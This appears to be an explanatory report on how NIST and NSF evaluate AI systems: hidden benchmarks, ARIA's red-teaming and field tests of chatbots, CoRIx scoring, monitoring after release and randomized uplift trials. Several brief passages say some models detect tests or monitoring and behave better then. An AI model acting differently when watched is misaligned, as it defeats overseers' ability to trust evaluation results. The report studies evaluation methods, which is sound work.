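Keeping a test hidden makes its mistakes harder to find. In *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, Soboroff credits TREC's openness with exposing errors in its data, because many researchers examined each dataset and NIST used what they learned to build the next one. Outsiders can read and question AITE's scoring formulas, but they can't check its images or labels. This matters most where internal checks are light, as in the genomics test, for which NIST relied on earlier validation of its approach and had an expert spot-check the new data.

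A hidden test also leaks information each time a developer gets a score. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, to a hidden test of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is 3.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 6 points too high on average. The developer could report that inflated score. The developer could also keep whichever changes seemed to raise the score, and so gradually fit the model to the test without seeing a question.

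The usual remedy is to limit how often developers can submit. NIST's face recognition tests make developers wait months before submitting again. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt propose that organizers announce a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, so that developers learn less from small differences due to chance. AITE's road map describes a queue for models but no limit on how often a developer can submit one.

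Participation is voluntary, and NIST posts the name of the organization that submitted each model, so a developer that expects a bad result has good reason to stay away. If the leading companies don't take part, AITE can't achieve its aim of measuring the state of the art. TREC could attract participants with data they couldn't get elsewhere, but AITE offers model developers only scores. NIST can test open models without their developers' help. Closed models are harder to test, because a company may not want to hand over its most valuable software. If the model stays on the company's servers, NIST has to send the hidden questions there.

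Results from a few narrow tasks also may not carry over to others. NIST warns in the FAQs that people shouldn't expect models to perform similarly on new data and tasks. A model that reads quantum-dot diagrams well might still be bad at tuning a device. NIST thinks some generalization may be possible with many more tests.

Refreshing the questions would help with leaks and overfitting. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* describes a video search task in which systems answered both a fixed set of queries and a new set each year from 2022 to 2025. The fixed set allows comparison between years, and the new queries test how well systems handle unfamiliar ones. If scores rose much faster on the fixed set, the organizers would have reason to suspect that developers had fitted their systems to it.

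Delayed release is another option. TREC releases its queries and judgments to non-participants several months after the workshop. NIST could likewise publish an AITE test once it had a replacement, so that outsiders could look for faulty items, though any corrections would come too late for decisions people had already made using the scores. Some data providers will join because they can't make their data public. For their tests, NIST could ask independent experts to check a random sample of items under a confidentiality agreement.

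## How can an AI system be tested in real use?

A hidden test stops developers from preparing for its questions, but an evaluator still chose them. Real users leave out important facts, change their minds halfway through a conversation and sometimes believe a wrong answer. The benefits agency's evaluator gave the model 100 clear questions, one at a time. A caseworker might ask about a family of four without mentioning that one member is a student, then base three more questions on the answer. The benchmark score is weak evidence of how well the model would handle this, or of whether the caseworker would notice a mistake.

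Rao and colleagues give other reasons why tests before release may not predict performance in use. Besides the model's own inconsistency, any of the tools, filters and servers around it can fail. Some models can also detect that they are in a test, so they may behave differently outside it.

NIST has people use AI systems in staged situations through its ARIA program, helps organizations design their own assessments through its TEVV-Athlon framework, and, in its report AI 800-4, examines how to monitor systems after release.

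### ARIA's three levels of testing

NIST announced ARIA in June 2024. The pilot's design comes from Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*. Every application had to go through three levels of testing:

- In *model testing*, evaluators use a few scripted prompts to check that the application does what its developer claims.
- In *red teaming*, people try to make the application break its rules, so that evaluators can learn when its safeguards fail.
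- In *field testing*, people use the application for an ordinary purpose, then report what they thought of it and what they would do next.

Five organizations submitted seven applications, all text chatbots, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Developers could keep their models on their own servers because NIST sent messages over the internet through a simple interface and logged the replies.

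Each application attempted one or more of three scenarios. They sound trivial because each one is a proxy for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Easier access to dangerous information, such as about biological materials |
| Meal Planner | Adapt meals to allergies, diets and preferences | Worse performance for some groups of people |
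| Pathfinder | Give factual travel advice | Confident false statements |

NIST uses the proxies so that it can study how people try to get protected information without itself handling anything dangerous or private. It can also reuse the scenarios for years. But a proxy needs its own evidence of construct validity. Developers train models to refuse questions about weapons, but probably few train them to keep the ending of a sitcom secret. An application could therefore be bad at hiding spoilers but good at withholding dangerous information, or the reverse.

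### What the testers and annotators did

In its pilot report, NIST (2025) lists only 16 prompts for the scripted tests: three about the series *Friends*, eight about a July 4th barbecue and five about a trip to Baltimore.

The 51 red teamers tried to make the applications reveal plot twists, recommend food containing allergens or give impossible directions, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. They could also succeed by making an application withhold information it was supposed to give. NIST counts both kinds of failure as violations of a *guardrail*, a rule about what an application may and may not share. Afterwards the red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took.

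The 19 field testers began by chatting about a topic of their choice. Then, for each scenario, they used an application until they felt they had the information they needed. They rated that information from 1 to 7 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. They also reported whether the application had revealed spoilers, ignored their dietary needs or given false travel information, and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

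Seven annotators then read the records of 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations. They judged, among other things, whether the application had violated a guardrail, whether its information was out of date and whether the conversation seemed unnatural. Of the 741 judgments about guardrail violations, 185 found a violation, 445 found none and 111 (15%) were undecided. NIST also reports a smaller set of "calibrated" judgments, with 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations make up 29% of the definite answers in the larger set and 18% in the calibrated one. The two sets may not cover the same dialogues, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rate depends partly on how annotators interpret the rule.

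### How CoRIx combines the judgments

ARIA uses the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) to measure how well an application keeps working across different real-world situations and users' expectations. NIST intends CoRIx to produce a tree of scores instead of a single number. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that one number is "often insufficient" for a system as complex as AI.

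Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how such trees work. The lowest level contains individual answers, and each score above it summarizes the scores directly below. In the pilot, NIST built the tree in five steps:

1. It converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. For example, a field tester's rating of 6 out of 7 for helpfulness becomes about 1.7.
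2. For each question, it combined the answers from different sessions.
3. It combined the questions into one score from annotators and one from testers, using the median for field testers and the mean for everyone else.
4. It averaged those two scores to get a result for each level of testing. The scripted tests had only an annotators' score, because no ordinary user took part.
5. It took the highest of the three results as the overall risk score.

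NIST published example trees for three applications. These trees cover only validity and reliability, although NIST plans for CoRIx to cover all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI listed in its risk management framework.

| Risk score (0 to 10) | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
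| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| – annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| – red teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| – annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| – field testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

Application B shows why a tree can be more useful than one score. Its field testers typically rated it middling for helpfulness and completeness, but strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. Perhaps it avoided spoilers by saying too little. A developer who saw only the overall score of 4.29 might tighten the guardrail, even though the testers' answers suggest loosening it.

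Application C has the worst overall score, but that score comes entirely from the scripted test. Its field testers were fairly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators caught, that the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The wording of the prompts supports the last two explanations, because two of the eight include "Actually, this is what I meant", which would be confusing if the application received each prompt separately.

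### How far to trust the pilot's scores

The scores depend heavily on how NIST combined the answers. Using the mean instead of the median for Application B's field testers would have lowered their score from 5.00 to 3.33 and the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55. Averaging the three levels of testing instead of taking the highest would have lowered Application C's overall score from 6.30 to 4.16. Taking the highest score makes sense for someone worried about the worst case, but when each level has few sessions, that score may be high only by chance.

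Some of the individual scores also look suspicious. On the question about superfluous information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. The applications did different tasks, so their scores are unlikely to match this closely by chance. The annotators made only 65 annotations in that whole category across the pilot, so NIST may have filled gaps with a common value. The scores for unnatural dialogue are nearly identical too. Greenberg and colleagues describe superfluous content and unnatural dialogue as recurring risks, but the pattern may come from the method rather than the applications.

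Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot to rank models, because the trees don't account for uncertainty. NIST adds that comparisons between the three applications aren't meaningful, since each did a different task. Even without these problems, ranking would be difficult because trees that share a structure and summary rules have only a *partial order*, in which one tree ranks below another only if it scores no higher at every point. Application A has a much lower overall score than Application C, but a higher one for guardrail violations in field testing (3.42 against 2.50), so neither tree would rank below the other even if both applications had done the same task.

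NIST decided which questions measured validity and reliability only after the testing was over. In future, it intends to choose them before testing, and to work on weighting the questions and reporting uncertainty. The field tests also had no comparison group, so they can't show whether people planned better trips than they would have with a search engine. Finding that out would take a randomized comparison of people with and without AI.

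The pilot is stronger evidence that the method is workable than that its scores are accurate. NIST collected results from scripted tests, attacks and ordinary conversations with the same application and put them on one scale. Its next publication on the method appears to be the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* rather than a larger evaluation. The manual, which NIST dates to September 18, 2026, describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for people who want to run one.

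### Designing an assessment for one organization

A benefits agency needs to know how an AI system will work for its own caseworkers and applicants, so a score on a test about TV spoilers is of little use to it. NIST's draft AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework, is for designing assessments that meet specific needs like these. It is meant to work for many kinds of AI, from older statistical models to agents.

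In the draft, an AI system goes through a set of *Events* and *Tools*, which produce data on *Blocks*. The Blocks relate to the concepts that the organization wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes Blocks as targeted measurement domains. Judging by the sporting metaphor, an Event is probably a testing activity, such as a red-teaming session, and a Tool probably collects or scores data, as a questionnaire does.

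Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. The benefits agency might go through them like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The agency states what it needs to know. Its benchmark showed that the model got 83 of 100 questions right, but not how often caseworkers would notice the mistakes.
2. **Define and construct.** The agency chooses two Blocks, error detection and time per case. For the Event, ten caseworkers will each check 30 of the model's answers, six of which are wrong. The Tools are an answer key and a timer.
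3. **Apply and measure.** The caseworkers catch 42 of the 60 mistakes, or 70%, and take about four minutes per answer.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** If the model is wrong 17% of the time and caseworkers miss 30% of its mistakes, about 5% of answers would still be wrong after checking. The agency compares this with its current error rate. It also asks what could make the figure misleading. For example, caseworkers who know they are in a test may check more carefully than usual.

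The last stage is the most valuable part of this example because a manager can act on an estimate that one answer in 20 would be wrong. Without that estimate, a report that caseworkers caught 70% of mistakes could sound good or bad.

Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, likes the draft because it has no standard list of tests to pass. In his experience, organizations can become very good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. He points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Before relying on an evaluation, he would want to know what the organization wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, what limitations affected the results and what it didn't test.

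This is good advice for an organization that wants the truth about its system. But an organization that designs its own assessment can make it easy, and a voluntary framework can't prevent this. A vendor, for example, has a reason to choose Events that its product handles well.

NIST took comments until October 6, asking whether its definitions were clear, whether the framework was flexible enough and which testing activities it failed to cover. It wanted to hear from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists, as well as from those who run evaluations. NIST has said it may release the comments, but they do not appear to be public yet.

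### Monitoring a system after release

The conditions in which people use the system keep changing after a trial ends. If the state raises its income limits for food aid and nobody updates the manual that the model uses, the model's accuracy will fall even though the model is the same. Monitoring is meant to catch problems like this. In a simple version, the agency records how well the system performs at the start, checks a sample of its answers every month and investigates if accuracy falls below a set threshold.

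Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation. They divide it into six categories, which the benefits agency can illustrate:

| Category | Question | What the agency might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of sampled answers that are correct |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Outages and slow replies |
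| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Whether caseworkers stop checking its answers |
| Security | Can it resist attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract applicants' personal data |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Whether its use follows state privacy rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups lose benefits they are entitled to |

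The report surveys problems but does not explain how to solve them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which wrote the report, started with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories with some help from three language models. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two were invitation-only, one with 33 people from federal agencies and the other with 26 outside experts. The third drew 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium, who proposed their own categories before criticizing CAISI's. Rao and colleagues put the total at more than 250 participants, although the attendance figures add up to 216. The literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the papers and the workshops by topic.

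This method is a reasonable way to find out what worries practitioners, but it does not measure how common each problem is. Most workshop participants were already interested in monitoring. The review also included no papers published after June 2025, so it missed much of the growth in agent use.

The most basic gap is a lack of trusted standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it and how to respond when something looked wrong. Existing AI incident databases each use their own criteria, so a pattern that spans several of them can be hard to see.

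Live questions also don't come with known correct answers, so the agency may learn that an answer was wrong only when an applicant wins an appeal months later. It could pay experts to check a sample, but this becomes expensive as use grows. Asking users is cheaper but less reliable. One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or respond only when they are unhappy.

Useful information is also divided between organizations. A developer knows how its model works but may not know what customers do with it, and customers may not know how the model works. Companies have little incentive to publish failures, and their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share. Some developers publish summaries of how people use their models, which protects privacy but loses detail. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, can't establish what a user meant to do with an answer.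 Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, so nobody may be able to monitor its use, and the developer can't recall a faulty version.

Some models may behave better when they can detect that their developer is monitoring them, which would make a clean record weaker evidence that they are safe. Rao and colleagues identify this as the main barrier specific to security monitoring. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure. The proof is based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

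Human factors produced the widest range of problems and took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature. Rao and colleagues read this difference as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors. Practitioners want to know who is using a system, how its users change their behavior over time and whether it flatters them. ARIA's field tests cover some of these questions, but only for short sessions. Finding out whether caseworkers gradually stop checking answers would take months of observation.

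### Tailored tests and comparable ones

| | ARIA | TEVV-Athlon | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at the start: recruiting testers, annotating dialogues and getting approval for research on people | Depends on the design, and each organization needs the expertise to make one | Continues for as long as the system is in use |
| Repeatability | Good for scripted prompts, weaker for conversations between people and chatbots | Good within an organization that documents its method | Poor, because nobody can recreate a month of real use |
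| Comparability between systems | Possible in principle when systems do the same scenario, but not in the pilot | Poor unless organizations share their Events and Tools | Poor between organizations, better for one system over time |

In all three approaches, a test that is closer to one organization's work is more useful to that organization but harder to compare with tests done elsewhere. The benefits agency's result depends on its caseworkers, its manual and the mistakes it chose. If another state used different mistakes and its staff caught 90%, nobody could tell whether it had better staff, a clearer model or an easier test. A vendor selling to both states would also have to go through two assessments.

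A company choosing between ten models will probably start with benchmarks, because it needs comparable results. If an agency is deciding whether to let one of those models advise applicants, it needs a test tailored to that job. When errors have serious consequences, skipping the tailored test seems worse than skipping the benchmarks, because a model that leads a benchmark may still be wrong for the job. But if every organization measures in its own way, researchers can't easily learn from the results.

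Przybocki says that NIST values both kinds of evaluation. Organizations can best address the tension by sharing only parts of a test. Two states could use the same questionnaire and the same 30 answers for caseworkers to check, then add questions about their own rules. ARIA's scenarios are designed to be reused, and evaluators can build a measurement tree from smaller trees that others have already used. NIST also runs an online Metrology Center that lists metrics, methods and tools, though it hasn't necessarily validated the tools it lists. The agency's outline for a draft standard on TEVV similarly provides a common framework without detailed instructions on methods.

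Sharing parts would make results easier to compare, but only if the people and tasks were similar too. A helpfulness rating of 6 out of 7 from a caseworker who checked the answer against a manual isn't equivalent to a 6 from someone planning a day in Baltimore. The two states have a much better chance of a fair comparison, since their caseworkers do nearly the same job. They would still need to give the shared questions in the same way and replace them at the same time once vendors had learned them.

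## How can the help that AI gives people be measured?

ARIA's field tests had no comparison group, so they couldn't measure *uplift*, the difference that having an AI system makes to what people achieve. If 35% of new caseworkers decide a difficult benefits case correctly with a model's help and 20% do so without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

Researchers also report uplift as a ratio. The same result is a *risk ratio* of 1.75 (35% divided by 20%) or an *odds ratio* of 2.15, because the odds of success rise from 0.25 to 0.54. Odds ratios tend to sound more impressive, so it matters which one a study uses.

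A model's score when tested alone doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the model helps people. A model that answers 83% of benefits questions correctly adds nothing for caseworkers who would have found the same answers in the manual. Users who ask incomplete questions or misjudge the answers may get less help than the score suggests. But a model with a mediocre score may help experts a lot if they can pick out its good suggestions.

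NIST's November draft on measuring this help, SP 2400-801, is titled *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* and is still open for comment. CAISSI needs uplift studies for its work on biological and chemical risks, and NIST said in March 2026 that it also wanted to inform voluntary practices for measuring "workforce or productivity uplift". The field is young. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies, and ten of them had worked on only one.

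### Designing a trial

The usual design is a randomized controlled trial, which medical researchers use to test drugs. The benefits agency would start with an exact question, such as whether access to Model A raises the share of new caseworkers who decide a difficult case correctly within an hour. This trial would measure only how well caseworkers do with AI now. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse this with how well users would do after a few years of practice.

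Next, the agency chooses what the comparison group gets. If that group has no tools at all, the trial measures the whole effect of having AI, but few people work that way. Giving the group ordinary internet access shows what AI adds to what people can already look up. Giving it an older model shows what the new model adds, which is often what a developer deciding on a release wants to know. However, comparing each model only with the one before can hide a gradual increase, which one of the researchers called a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five successive models adds 5 points over the one before, every trial may find too little to worry about, although the total is 25 points.

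The participants should resemble the people whose performance matters, but recruiting such people is often expensive or impossible. A researcher studying legal work recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. Researchers studying misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals instead. Participants' skill with AI also matters, so researchers can measure it beforehand, give everyone the same training, or balance the groups by experience.

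Random assignment then decides who gets the AI. If caseworkers chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might choose it, and they might have done better even without it. A laboratory trial by the research organization Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took unusual care with this step. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using NIST's Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers, and the team registered in advance which numbers it would use so that nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result.

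People with and without AI do the same task, and the people who score it shouldn't know who had AI. Active Site gave participants coded identities and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Participants will know whether they have AI, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may come from what they expect AI to do for them. Whether that is a flaw depends on the research question, since real users have expectations too.

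Researchers should compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, including people who ignored the AI or dropped out. Excluding those people would undo the randomization, because caseworkers who persist with an awkward tool may be more diligent than those who give up, and their results would make the tool look more effective than it is.

### How many people does a trial need?

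A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For success rates of *p*<sub>1</sub> without AI and *p*<sub>2</sub> with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

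The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 35%, the term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.2275 = 0.3875, and the squared difference is 0.0225. The result is 7.85 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 136 people per group. Because the difference is squared, detecting smaller effects requires much larger groups. A rise from 20% to 27.5% would take about 500 people per group.

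| People per group | Chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | ±22 points |
| 55 | 43% | ±16 points |
| 136 | 80% | ±10 points |
| 300 | 99% | ±7 points |

Suppose the agency can find only 30 people per group, and six succeed without the model and seven with it. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to 24. The agency could conclude that the model probably doesn't lift success from 20% to 50%, but not that the model is useless, because the 15-point gain it hoped for is well inside the interval. A positive result would also be hard to interpret. With success rates around these levels, a difference must reach about 22 points to be statistically significant, so if the true effect were 15 points, any significant result would overestimate it.

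The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study of that median size, split into two groups of 55, would miss the caseworkers' 15-point improvement more often than it would detect it.

A study can use fewer people if each of them does several tasks. Results from the same person are related, like results on questions about the same passage, so ten cases from one caseworker provide less information than ten cases from ten caseworkers. If each person handled ten cases and the correlation between one person's results were 0.2, the agency would need 2.8 times as many results but only about 39 people per group.

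All of this depends on guessing the success rates before the trial. J-PAL's *Quick guide to power calculations*, written for researchers who run trials with partner organizations, explains how to find such inputs. For a new AI model on a new task, there may be little earlier data on which to base the guess.

### Software developers with and without AI

In the best-known productivity trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects. A simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether the programmer could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Each programmer therefore worked both with and without AI, which removes much of the noise from differences between people.

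The programmers listed the tasks before the coin flip. Listing them first matters because some earlier studies counted lines of code or pieces of work submitted, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done.

METR (2026) found that programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is strong evidence against measuring uplift by asking people how much AI helped.

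The slowdown result is now dated, because the programmers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models from early 2025. They were working on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other work or to later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 jobs.

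| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to time savings, but neither rules out a slowdown. Both probably understate the savings. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some jobs for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the jobs assigned to the no-AI condition, so the trial was losing the people and tasks for which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further. Programmers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how long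 a job had taken.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would stop participants from withholding particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join if they risked losing AI entirely, and the trial would have less statistical power.

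### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site's trial tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work, a question on the center's list of open problems. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks that together represent a workflow with potential for misuse. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI, and 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

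The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half, so this result alone doesn't show whether AI helped or hurt.

The team had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the work was much harder for beginners than the experts and pilot tests had suggested. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

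Other results suggested a modest benefit. In one task, keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in a one-sided test for improvement (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The first comparison deserves more weight because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned.

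People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked within the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, I would treat the estimate as a useful summary rather than a confirmed effect.

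AI helps beginners far more with work on a computer than with work in a lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. A novice can give a model a written question and copy the answer, but can't handle cells that way. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

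### Weaknesses of trials, and some replies

Trials are slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. Two new models came out during the trial, and participants got access to them. Repeating a trial on a new model requires new participants, whereas a benchmark can be rerun overnight. Developers could help by keeping a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study. When they release a product in stages, they could also work with researchers to compare customers who have it with those who will get it later, provided the order doesn't depend on who would benefit most.

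If models keep improving, a finding that AI gives people little or no help with a task may be out of date within months, while a finding that it already helps will probably remain true. This is a problem for safety decisions, because a finding of little or no help is the reassuring result.

Volunteers in a trial may also differ from the people they are meant to represent. Most of Active Site's were undergraduates paid by the hour, and a determined attacker might be more skilled, more persistent or willing to try a different route. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. An average can also hide a few people whom AI helps a great deal, and in security those few may be the ones who matter. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Finding representative participants is easier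 for ordinary workplace uses, because an employer can run the trial on its own staff.

People in the comparison group may use AI anyway. If a fifth of the agency's comparison group did so and benefited as much as the group given AI, the comparison group's success rate would rise from 20% to 23%. The measured uplift would shrink from 15 points to 12, and the agency would need about 221 people per group instead of 136 to detect it. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops it supplied and on its network, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to occasional use. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Other researchers suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Such controls are much harder to keep up over months in a real workplace.

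When a trial finds no effect, the reason may be low power, a model that doesn't help, or people who used it badly. Readers can use the confidence interval to judge whether low power is a plausible explanation, but they can't do so if a report gives only "no significant difference". The other two explanations are harder to separate. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, which suggests they missed some of what the model could do. Heavier users did no better on the cell task, but this is weak evidence that more use wouldn't have helped, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Adding a third group with much more training in using AI would be a better test, but it would require 50% more participants.

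Readers also need to know what a study did. One researcher complained that developers' published reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Researchers should keep some details of hazardous work private, but they can usually publish the number of participants, the comparison, the time allowed and the uncertainty interval around the result.

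## What does NSF contribute?

NSF's mission is to advance science by funding proposals from scientists, engineers and educators around the country, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. It doesn't test AI systems itself, so its influence on AI evaluation depends on whom it funds, what they publish and what facilities they build.

NSF usually announces a subject, researchers propose projects, and reviewers help NSF choose among them. This can take a long time. For example, on September 2, 2025, NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for an organization to run a national computing program. Applicants had until December to declare their interest and until February 4, 2026 to send full proposals. NSF announced the winner on September 1, 2026, almost a year after the call.

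### AI-ready test beds

In July 2024 NSF launched a program to adapt places that already host experiments, such as a test track or a research farm, into *AI-ready test beds* where researchers could study how AI affects people. In *Planning Grants to Create Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Ready Test Beds*, the agency says that developers often release AI systems before anyone fully understands how they affect users, and that tests often use too few samples to generalize beyond a handful of uses.

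The program began with planning grants of up to $200,000 over two years. These pay for forming a team, collecting pilot data and working out how to manage a test bed, but not for building one. Applicants first sent an outline, and those NSF encouraged could submit a proposal by November 13, 2024. NSF staff, a panel, individual outside reviewers or a combination of them could review the proposals.

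NSF announced more than $2 million in grants in August 2025, which at $200,000 each would be more than ten. It described four of them:

| Project and leader | Existing facility | What researchers would develop or test |
|---|---|---|
| STAIRWAI, Rutgers University | COSMOS, a city-scale wireless test bed in West Harlem | AI that manages wireless networks, and networks that support AI |
| AI4Ag, Cornell University | Cornell Agricultural Systems test bed | AI that helps farmers grow crops with less water and fertilizer |
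| TRACE, University of Maryland, Baltimore County | Not named in the announcement | AI, robots and sensors for responding to fires, storms and earthquakes |
| SmartSenseAI Lab, University of Michigan | Mcity 2.0, a test site for autonomous vehicles | Self-driving cars, drones and their algorithms in complete driving scenarios |

Of the four projects, Michigan's is the most clearly about evaluation. A program that recognizes pedestrians in 99% of stored photographs may still cause a crash if it recognizes them too late for the car to brake, and researchers can find that out only by testing the whole car. NSF describes the other three projects mainly in terms of what AI could do for network operators, farmers and rescue teams. These projects could still produce good tests, since showing that AI saves water requires measuring how much water comparable fields use.

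NSF's account of the program's purpose changed between the call for proposals and the awards. It launched the program in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order and wanted test beds where researchers could study harms to individuals and communities. When it announced the grants, it presented them as implementing President Trump's AI Action Plan and put more emphasis on getting technology to market. Proposals were due eight months before the plan came out, so the projects probably changed less than NSF's description of them.

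Brian Stone, who was performing the NSF director's duties, responded to the Action Plan by promising test beds "to evaluate real-world AI systems with transparency and rigor" (*Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*). The planning grants are a small step toward that. Teams can later apply for money to build a full test bed, but a planning grant doesn't commit NSF to funding one. If planning takes the full two years and the next competition takes as long as the first, construction money would arrive in about 2028, four years after the program began.

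### The National AI Research Resource

Evaluating many models requires access to them and a lot of computing power, and academics can get both through NSF's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR's pilot began in January 2024 with partners including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). By September 2026, it had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners, according to NSF.

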